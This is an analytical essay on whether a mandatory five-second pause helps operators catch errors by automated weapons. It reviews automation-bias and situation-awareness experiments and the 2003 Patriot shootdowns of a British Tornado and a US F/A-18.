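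The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that excessive distrust was a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it appears to count every participant who did not switch, including those whose first answer already matched the AI's advice. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it covered every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet.

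| Experiment | Time for the first judgement | How often wrong advice prevailed | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No limit | About 53% (estimated from their figures) | Right first answers that the robot contradicted |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, civilians | 7 or 10 seconds | 18.2% (model estimate) | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | 8.3% (model estimate) | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
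| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | About 7% | All assessments with the AI's help |

The percentages are not directly comparable. In the aircraft experiment, some people had already given the wrong answer before they saw the wrong advice, so there was no right answer for it to change. In untimed practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians about 35 per cent. Both figures are well below the estimate for Holbrook's participants, who had all the time they wanted but had to rely on memory. People in the aircraft experiment had less time but could check their answers against a guide, which may have mattered more than the time limit.

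None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice before making any judgement, so they do not show how much judging first helps. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do not report separate results for 7 and 10 seconds, and those results would not have isolated the effect of time because how much of the aircraft was visible also changed. They compare how well cadets and civilians resist bad advice, but the cause of the difference is uncertain. The cadets had more military training and knew more about AI, but they also took part three years after the civilians. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The wider survey by Horowitz and Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to trust it too much.

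Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as well-judged trust. It might be in real life, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the label made cadets more willing to follow good and bad advice alike. Certification of the kind Viteznik proposes could therefore improve the systems but also make it harder for operators to reject the errors that remain.

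There is still reason to expect that judging first would help. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate when making their final one. An operator who hasn't formed a view of the track before the label appears has nothing of their own to weigh against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently.

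ARI's pause would begin too late for the operator to judge a track before seeing the system's label. A designer could instead hide the label while the radar is still tracking, ask the operator to mark the track as friendly, hostile or unknown, and then reveal it. That need not delay the shot if the operator answers before the system is ready to recommend one. This would be hard to do for every track in a raid, though it might work for the few near friendly air routes. Answering first could also make operators stick to their own wrong judgements. In Rosbach's experiment, participants crossed the 25 per cent line to follow the program in only 67 of 560 cases. The program was right in 29 of those 67, so a group more attached to its first estimates would have lost those corrections too.

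### Why a wait may leave the first answer standing

In approval mode, a five-second minimum mostly delays operators who have already made up their minds, and it does not require them to look again. Skitka's results suggest that people who follow bad instructions have often not looked at the contrary evidence, and that telling them to verify does not change this much. Disabling the approval button for five seconds could have as little effect as the word "Verify" did.

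More time with the machine's answer in view may also make people more comfortable with it. The pathology staff were more confident in their estimates when they had the program's figure (3.64 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.30 without it), and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. Even without a countdown, they moved about halfway towards its estimate.

Whether people reject wrong advice depends on effort as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A mandatory pause delays approval but doesn't make it take more work. If approving takes one click while refusing means calling headquarters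 and explaining why, approving is still easier after a five-second wait. A weapon's designer could require the operator to enter the track's speed and IFF response before approving, which would make the operator look at both.

A compulsory wait might still help operators who already have doubts but feel they must answer quickly. Where commanders reward speed, an operator would gain nothing by approving in one second if the button did not work until the fifth, and could take a second look without seeming slow. The benefit would come from removing social pressure. Neither Rosbach's experiment, which used a countdown, nor Boussemart's, which changed the orders, tested this.

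### Approval and veto

A pause in veto mode gives the supervisor a later deadline for stopping the shot, so it is closer to the experiments that varied deadlines. The evidence that people rely less on a machine when they have more time therefore applies more directly to veto mode than to approval mode. So does the finding that a countdown did not make the pathology staff follow wrong advice more often.

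None of these experimenters compared approving a machine's choice with vetoing it. Skitka's flight task comes closest, because the same students could make both kinds of error. They followed about 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions and missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce. A supervisor in veto mode is in a somewhat different position from the students who missed those events, because the weapon normally displays the target it has selected. The supervisor is alerted, but must act to prevent the shot.

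Training may be less useful to a supervisor who must notice what the machine has not flagged. When Skitka explained automation bias to her students, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events as before. Learning to distrust an instruction seems easier than learning to notice that something needs doing. The West Point experiment could not test this, because participants who received no recommendation had no opportunity to change their answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they could measure only the errors people make by following bad advice.

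A supervisor who lets a wrong engagement run may also feel less responsible than an operator who approved one, and so have less reason to use the extra seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. In Skitka's flight task, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

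### From the laboratory to the crew

Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers whose decisions put no lives at risk. The cadets did better than civilians, which suggests that laboratory studies may overstate the problem for soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But cadets are not yet officers or air-defence operators, and they took a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, with few of the pressures of a night shift in a combat zone.

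*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 military aircrew at the French air force academy's research centre. The aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds a drone proposed a target and briefly stated where it lay in relation to another object, and the aircrew had up to ten seconds to say whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were wrong. In the first flight the aircrew answered wrongly about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

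They took 7.5 to 8 seconds on average, well over ARI's minimum, so a five-second pause would rarely have affected them. Eighteen of them then practised the judgements alone for 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. The next day their error rate was 25 per cent, against 43 per cent for the 22 who had not practised, and they answered in about 6.0 seconds, against 7.1. A quick answer can therefore be a sign of skill, and a rule that treats speed as a sign of carelessness will sometimes slow down the best operators.

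No group in the experiment had more than ten seconds, so it does not show how extra time would have affected untrained aircrew. The error rates also combine wrong statements that the aircrew accepted with correct ones they rejected. And the task tested spatial reasoning, which may improve faster with practice than the ability to recognise a misclassified aircraft. Even so, 45 minutes of practice made a large difference under the same time limit.

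Machine errors are also much more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a fielded weapon. The advice was wrong half the time at West Point and in the French simulator, and Holbrook's robot chose at random. People may be worse at catching mistakes when a system makes fewer of them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew whose system has been right a thousand times may find it harder to reject the next recommendation than the students in these experiments did.

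The use-of-force experiments did not test advice from current AI models either. Holbrook's robot had no knowledge to offer, and the West Point experiment presented random answers as advice from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Fluent explanations from an AI system may change the problem again. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that simplistic explanations and hard-to-follow explanations can both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Reading an explanation would also use up part of the pause.

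Experiments on individuals also miss the effect of orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from the operator's psychology. In a separate footnote about Lavender, they cite later Washington Post reporting and say that early accounts of Israeli officers having only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. If so, orders may have contributed more than time pressure to any errors there.

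## How many seconds a person needs to understand a scene

Viteznik's case for a five-second pause depends on how quickly a person can take in a scene, which the experiments on wrong advice were not designed to measure. She took both her minimum of three seconds and her point of diminishing returns, seven seconds, from a Dutch experiment with drivers. She took her upper limit of ten seconds from a Canadian experiment with simulated infantry.

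### Rebuilding a motorway from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars nearby. Each person watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they had unlimited time to recreate its final moment by placing cars on a view from above and marking each as slower than their own, faster, or the same speed.

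Errors in the number of cars levelled off at about 7 seconds and errors in their positions at about 12. Judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Lu and colleagues think people have to find the cars before they can watch each one long enough to see whether it is gaining on them. This fits the eye-tracking data, in which people glanced at the mirrors often at first and less often later.

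Viteznik's three-second figure has a weaker basis. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. The shortest time was three seconds, but the participants generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. In the main experiment, people stopped getting better at putting cars in the correct lane after three seconds, but there were only three lanes. Neither result shows that awareness is impossible below three seconds.

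Her claim about gains up to seven seconds is also shaky. The table gives the average improvement with longer clips, divided by how much that improvement varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means people did slightly worse.

| What people judged | 3 to 7 seconds | 7 to 12 seconds | 12 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
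| Positions of cars | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Relative speeds | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Overall layout | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Whether they had had enough time | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.07 |

As viewing time rose from three to seven seconds, people became better at reproducing the overall layout, but hardly better at counting the cars, placing them or judging their speeds. The main change was that they felt less rushed. Clips of different lengths showed different traffic, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, the results give little reason to think that people understand much more after five seconds than after three.

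Participants who said they had too little time did not do significantly worse than the others, so whether people felt they had enough time was a poor guide to how well they did. An operator who feels ready to approve a shot may therefore not be ready.

Lu and colleagues say nobody can recommend a single time for all situations, because the time needed depends so much on how complex the traffic is. They also warn that their figures may be too low, because their participants were young, came from an engineering university, had nothing else to do and knew they would have to reproduce the scene. The experiment mainly tested perception, the lowest level of situation awareness, and did not test whether participants understood what any of the cars meant for the driver.

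### Speed on a radar screen

In air defence, speed and flight path help to show whether a track is an aircraft or a missile and where it is going. If operators needed 20 seconds to judge speed, a five-second pause would end before they could use speed to challenge the system's label.

But a radar measures speed, and the console can show it as a number. An operator who knows what speeds to expect can read it at once, so the drivers' 20 seconds is too long an estimate for judging speed. The operator still needs time to notice changes. An aircraft turning at three degrees a second changes its heading by 15 degrees in five seconds and by 60 degrees in twenty. On a console, the 15-degree turn could look like a small wobble in the track, while the 60-degree turn might show that the pilot is joining the route home.

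Training also shortens the time people need, though less so for hard cases. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second detected 70 per cent of the obvious cancers and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. Similarly, an experienced operator may recognise an ordinary track at a glance but need much longer to notice that a friendly jet has the wrong label.

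### Ten seconds out of date

Nobody in the Canadian experiment had to wait, although Viteznik's article for ARI uses it to show the cost of "just waiting".

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had volunteers play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. In one experiment, players did both better with a rifle-mounted light that identified friends, or with a handheld map that showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot.

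In the next experiment, 24 people played four rounds with the map. It showed current positions in the first and last rounds, and positions that were ten seconds old in the two middle rounds. Players learned of the delay only before the third round. They shot significantly more friends in both middle rounds, and the warning made no difference. They shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every round.

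A map that updates late shows a friend where he used to be, so a player who sees a figure where the map shows nobody takes him for an enemy. A mandatory pause would cause this kind of mistake only if the weapon's software froze the operator's picture when it made its recommendation.

The experiment could support a longer pause for a force with slow data links. If positions arrive ten seconds late, an operator who waits ten seconds can see where friendly soldiers were when the target appeared. This would help most with stationary targets.

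Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", although it matched a goal for updating positions in military exercises. They did not analyse how quickly people fired, because they could not tell when a player had noticed a figure and when he had identified it. Their results therefore can't show how long a soldier should take to decide. The upper limit on a pause has to come from the time available in the engagement.

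### Drivers taking back the wheel

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request that the driver take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In a 2019 analysis of 520 cases that they cite, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

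The averages also don't show how slow some drivers are. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do in light traffic took 2.58 seconds on average to start steering or braking. In another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33. If the times followed a normal distribution, about 99 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second would have responded within five seconds. These percentages are rough, because real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses and the older drivers were in no urgent danger.

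Drivers can start steering before they understand the road. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but that awareness added little to explaining takeover time. Designers therefore have to allow drivers more time than they need to touch the controls. Liang and colleagues calculate that the studies they compared recommended adding an average of six seconds to a takeover time of about 2.65 seconds, for a total of nearly nine seconds.

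Of eleven studies that suggest how much warning a car should give, one suggests five seconds and the others suggest seven or more. But six of the eleven recommended the longest of several warning times they tested, so their figures partly reflect which times the researchers chose to test.

The best support for Viteznik's figure is the study by Mok and others that suggests five seconds. As Lu and colleagues describe it, only a few drivers given two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. Researchers find that drivers with more time generally take longer to respond and drive better when they do. This suggests drivers use at least some of the extra time, though nothing forces them to wait.

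Too much time can also be a problem for drivers, who may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time suits everyone, and want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. A weapon could in principle do something similar, for example by allowing more time for a new track than for one the operator has been watching.

### What the operator knew before the alert

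Whether the operator has already been following a track may matter more than the length of the pause. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) reports that earlier recommendations of three to five seconds for drivers came from the average times of expert drivers who were "just waiting to take over". Drivers who had been doing something else would need longer to understand the road.

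*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel et al., 2016) compared people who drove throughout a simulator session with people who took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who took over needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as accurately as those who had been driving all along.

Supervisors who are watching can act before any alert. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 real-road takeovers by drivers who were supposed to be supervising a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. Among those who braked or steered, 65.6 per cent began before the system switched off. Some systems switch off because the driver has intervened, so the figure mainly shows how often drivers acted on their own initiative.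 The data leave out occasions when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

In air defence, operators can identify an aircraft from its track history. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993), in *Who Goes There*, observes that if a radar aircraft detects a fighter taking off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that the fighter is an enemy. But the track is difficult to maintain, and an operator who loses it and picks it up again may be no better off than one who had never tracked the fighter.

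The time an operator has had to look at a track is therefore:

viewing time = time spent watching before the recommendation + pause

Under a five-second rule, an operator who has already watched a track for ten seconds gets fifteen in all, more than Lu's participants needed for their accuracy on positions to level off. An operator who first notices the track at the alert gets five. Seeing tracks earlier gives a crew more viewing time without delaying the shot, whereas a longer pause delays every engagement. But a track can be on the screen without anybody looking at it, and Lu and colleagues cite research that people can track up to five moving objects at once. In a busy sky, a crew will notice many tracks only at the alert.

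### Deriving a number

The motorway experiment alone could support several different minimum times. Three seconds is enough if the operator only needs to know which lane a car is in. Counting the cars takes about seven seconds, locating them about twelve, and judging their speeds twenty or more. The minimum for weapons therefore depends on which mistake the operator should be able to catch.

The next step would be to test trained crews on the real console. Experimenters could give some tracks the wrong label, limit the time to decide to, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and record how many errors the crews caught and how many correct recommendations they refused. They would need to test tracks the crew had been following separately from new ones. To avoid Bryant and Smith's problem, they could have operators select a track as soon as they noticed it, or use an eye tracker.

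Viteznik's Tornado figure and the French aircrew's answer times cannot replace such a test, because the Tornado figure does not isolate the crew's decision and the answer times come from a spatial-reasoning task.

Even good measurements would not settle how long the pause should be. They might show, for example, that crews catch a third of mislabelled jets in five seconds and half in ten, but someone would still have to decide what share is enough and how much delay to accept for it. The driving research supports a minimum that rules out approvals after a second or two. Five seconds would do that, but the research does not show that five is better than four or seven.

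## The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Nobody appears to have published a test of trained crews at real consoles with mislabelled jets on the screen. The closest evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army classified its investigators' reports, so the public record consists of official summaries, press accounts and the writings of John Hawley, whose team read the investigators' documents and interviewed staff at the Army's air-defence base in Texas. These accounts conflict on some points, including how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide.

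### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, had begun their descent. Both died instantly. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

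The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

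Much of what went wrong happened before the Tornado appeared on the screen. Patriot's software classifies a missile as hostile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground forces during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

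The Tornado's crew probably did not know that the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, was faulty. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that did not always trigger the cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew unaware of the fault would not have known to use it.

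Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. How much more likely is hard to tell, because a power failure that disabled Mode 4 may have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery may have lacked the codes because it had poor communications. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

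Training made the crew less likely to doubt what they saw. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Army taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but had not practised recognising the specific threats from Iraq or false alarms.

The board also found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

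### One minute or ten seconds

Viteznik, by contrast, gives a figure of less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The footnote in ARI's paper cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), but Hawley gives no such figure there.

The ten-second figure probably comes from Hawley's 2007 report, where he writes that the time to decide on an engagement is very short against ballistic missiles, and was "less than 10 seconds in the case of the fratricide involving the British Tornado". He mentions this in passing, while discussing whether a new command post could work fast enough, and cites no source. His figure covers only the decision, but ARI's version applies the same ten seconds to detection, decision and the missile's flight combined.

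That version is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. According to The Times, the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit it. To cover that distance in ten seconds, the missile would have had to average about 2.6 kilometres a second, more than seven times the speed of sound, even if the crew had decided instantly. The Times' account isn't fully reliable either, since it equates 16 miles with one minute's flying time, which implies that the Tornado was approaching its base at over 1,500 kilometres an hour. But even at half the reported distance, the missile's flight would have taken most of the ten seconds.

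The jet's height also suggests that more than ten seconds passed between the Tornado meeting the missile criteria and the impact. It began its descent at 23,000 feet, according to The Times, and the missile hit it about 5,000 feet lower. The RAF board found that it met the criteria as it started down. To lose that much height in ten seconds, it would have had to descend at about 550 kilometres an hour.

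Hawley's original figure is easier to reconcile with the board's. The crew may have had a minute but decided in less than ten seconds, which would fit their training to engage early. They may also have thought they had much less time than they did. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that from the crew's perspective the track was descending rapidly towards their radar and "would impact within seconds". It describes the descent as much steeper than a normal landing, but the RAF board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base.

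Another ten-second figure comes from the F/A-18 shootdown. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the pilot's father said his son saw two missiles launch and that they destroyed his plane less than ten seconds later. This interval is part of the missiles' flight time and doesn't measure how long the crew had to decide.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT slides, gives a rough timeline for engaging a ballistic missile: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and send data to the missile. A decision in less than ten seconds would be slightly faster than the crew's range for verification and identification, and a one-minute decision would be at the top of it.

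| Time | What it measures | Case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 seconds | Time the crew had to decide | Tornado | Ministry of Defence |
| Less than 10 seconds | Time for the engagement decision | Tornado | Hawley, 2007 |
| Less than 10 seconds | Detection to impact | Tornado | ARI |
| Less than 10 seconds | From the pilot seeing the launch to impact | F/A-18 | NBC News |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Crew verifies and identifies the target | Ballistic missiles in general | Bertuccelli |

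Viteznik uses the short figure to argue that an operator in that position can only witness the machine's decision. If the RAF board is right, the crew had time for a second look and did not use it. That would weaken her account of the accident but help her proposal in one respect, because a five-second pause would have fitted easily into the minute.

### What waiting could have done for the Tornado

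Of the three ways a pause can prevent a wrong shot, the RAF board's finding most directly supports allowing time for fresh evidence. A missile homing on a radar keeps coming towards it, while a jet returning to an airfield levels off or turns. As the Tornado's path came to look less like a missile's, the software would probably have relabelled the aircraft without anyone at the console having to think about it.

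The board did not say how long that would have taken. ARI's minimum of five seconds is a twelfth of the time the crew had, and nothing in the public record shows that the Tornado would have changed course enough in that time. The finding supports using all the time available more than it supports any fixed number of seconds.

Even with time to deliberate, the crew would have had little information to weigh. The screen showed a missile, the flight profile fitted one, and the IFF query had gone unanswered. To doubt the label, they needed to know that the classification criteria were very broad, or that friendly jets returned by that route, occasionally with a transponder that had failed. Their training had not prepared them for false alarms, and the planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

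Contact with headquarters might have saved the aircraft, but five seconds was hardly enough time for it. The battery would have had to send a question through the neighbouring battery and wait for an answer, which might have been possible in a minute. With its own data link, the battery could have had a better picture before the alert and might not have needed to ask. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command posts and software to classify aircraft better among the improvements made after the war.

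### Standby

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units added their own pause by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. A crew could wait as long as it liked, provided it understood that returning a launcher to ready would end the pause.

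On the night of 2 April, ten days after the Tornado's loss, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s from central Iraq back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

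The tactical director, the officer in charge of the battle at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles hit White's aircraft and killed him.

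Press accounts of the order differed. The Washington Post, paraphrasing Central Command's summary, reported that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quoted the summary, in which the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and staff violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account better. However, according to the summary, the staff also had to launch an interceptor quickly, so the director might have ordered the shot a few seconds later anyway.

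If Hawley is right, the pause failed because readying the launchers had become the decision to fire. The second look was supposed to come between those two steps. Under the new arrangement, readying the launchers removed the crews' barrier against an automatic shot, but the order still sounded like preparation, and neither the screen nor the procedures made this effect clear.

Under ARI's timed pause, the system would have counted down five seconds after the launchers came to ready, so the director could at least have seen that an engagement was under way. He might still not have stopped it, because he believed the missile was real. The case is therefore stronger evidence against an improvised hold than against a fixed delay. It also shows why a law requiring a pause would need to specify what ends the pause. ARI cites the case as an example of nominal supervision failing, but draws no lesson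 from it for the design of its own pause.

### Echo Battery and Alpha Battery

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, later reconstructed the night from unnamed sources. His account is hard to check because he was no longer with the battery when it fired and none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that Echo Battery's display showed a missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit Echo's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab for more data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery's missiles launched before anyone could check.

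Another battery, Alpha, was about 100 miles to the south. Its screen showed the other F/A-18 first as an unknown object and then as a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but it was farther back and had more time, so its officers waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. The second jet got home.

If Riggs' sources were right, this is the closest comparison in the record between a crew that had time and one that didn't. But time was only part of the difference. Alpha's officers looked at data that could show the error, and they were willing to hold fire despite an order. They also faced a less immediate threat than a missile apparently about to land on their own position.

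The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles. The battery had lost contact with the command post and, according to Riggs, had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held back. His sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The commanders' doubt, which had been missing the night before, kept the battery from firing when the standby measure had failed to do so. Holding fire could also have been disastrous if some of the missiles had been real.

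False tracks were common, and most did no harm. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that Patriot's computers usually corrected such mistakes on their own. This supports waiting for fresh evidence, since a false track may vanish or change its label within seconds. In Echo's case, however, the new evidence was another battery's report, which made things worse.

The batteries' reports were probably not independent. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggests that nearby batteries picked up one another's radar signals, and that the software matched the resulting phantom targets with real aircraft. If so, several batteries could agree because they shared the same fault. Outside contact would have helped only if it had reached somebody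 with a different source of information, such as a radar aircraft.

Before the invasion, Riggs had seen outside contact prove more useful. Soldiers in a command post were watching an apparent ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The employee evidently had information that the screen did not show.

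It is unclear what a check of the data would have shown the Echo crew. Hawley thinks the track was a phantom, separate from the jet. In his account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. A jet's speed would have shown that it was not a missile, but a phantom track might have had a missile's speed as well as its symbol. Alpha's experience suggests that the check was worth making, although Alpha's track may have had a different cause.

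### The abort that nobody ordered

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. The board concluded that the evidence available at the time was enough for him to have done so.

Hawley calls the board's conclusion an obvious example of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it, and probably did not know they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

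The pilot's father told reporters what Navy officials had told him about how long the director had to abort, which was less than ten seconds according to NBC News and probably no more than four according to CBS News. In that time, the director would have had to realise that his order had fired missiles, doubt a track that two batteries and his own staff had confirmed, and order the abort. If he was wrong to doubt it, an Iraqi missile, possibly with a chemical warhead, would land on American troops.

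The board and Hawley may both be right, because they answer different questions. The director may have had access to the data he needed to recognise the mistake, as Riggs' account of the unused tab suggests, but no particular reason to look for it. The missiles' flight gave him roughly as much time as ARI's pause would have, but he was apparently still confident in the track, so the extra time did not help.

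### Taking away the authority to fire

After the second loss, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. A battery could then engage only if it was in contact with the Air Force's controllers and had their specific authorisation.

Requiring controllers' permission to fire would have guarded against both of the 2003 accidents, provided the controllers had better information than the battery. But Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission before engaging a ballistic missile, so the decision to require it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how many the batteries would have missed. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

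Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The second instruction would not have helped a battery without Mode 1 codes, such as the one that shot down the Tornado.

The Army eventually replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls standby "not a good solution" and says that Weapon Safe has the same effect without its drawback. Operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, so preparing the launchers no longer fires them.

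Weapon Safe imposes no minimum delay, so an operator can consent in one second, and a crew trained to trust the system may well do so. But it does prevent the weapon from firing just because someone forgot what a setting meant. For the F/A-18 error as Hawley describes it, requiring a separate act of consent is a more direct remedy than a mandatory pause.

### Two in eleven

Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, including the two against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army emphasised the other nine, which were against ballistic missiles, and counted them all as successful. The Defense Science Board was sure of eight and thought the ninth was probably a success. It judged the missile defence as a whole "a substantial success". None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

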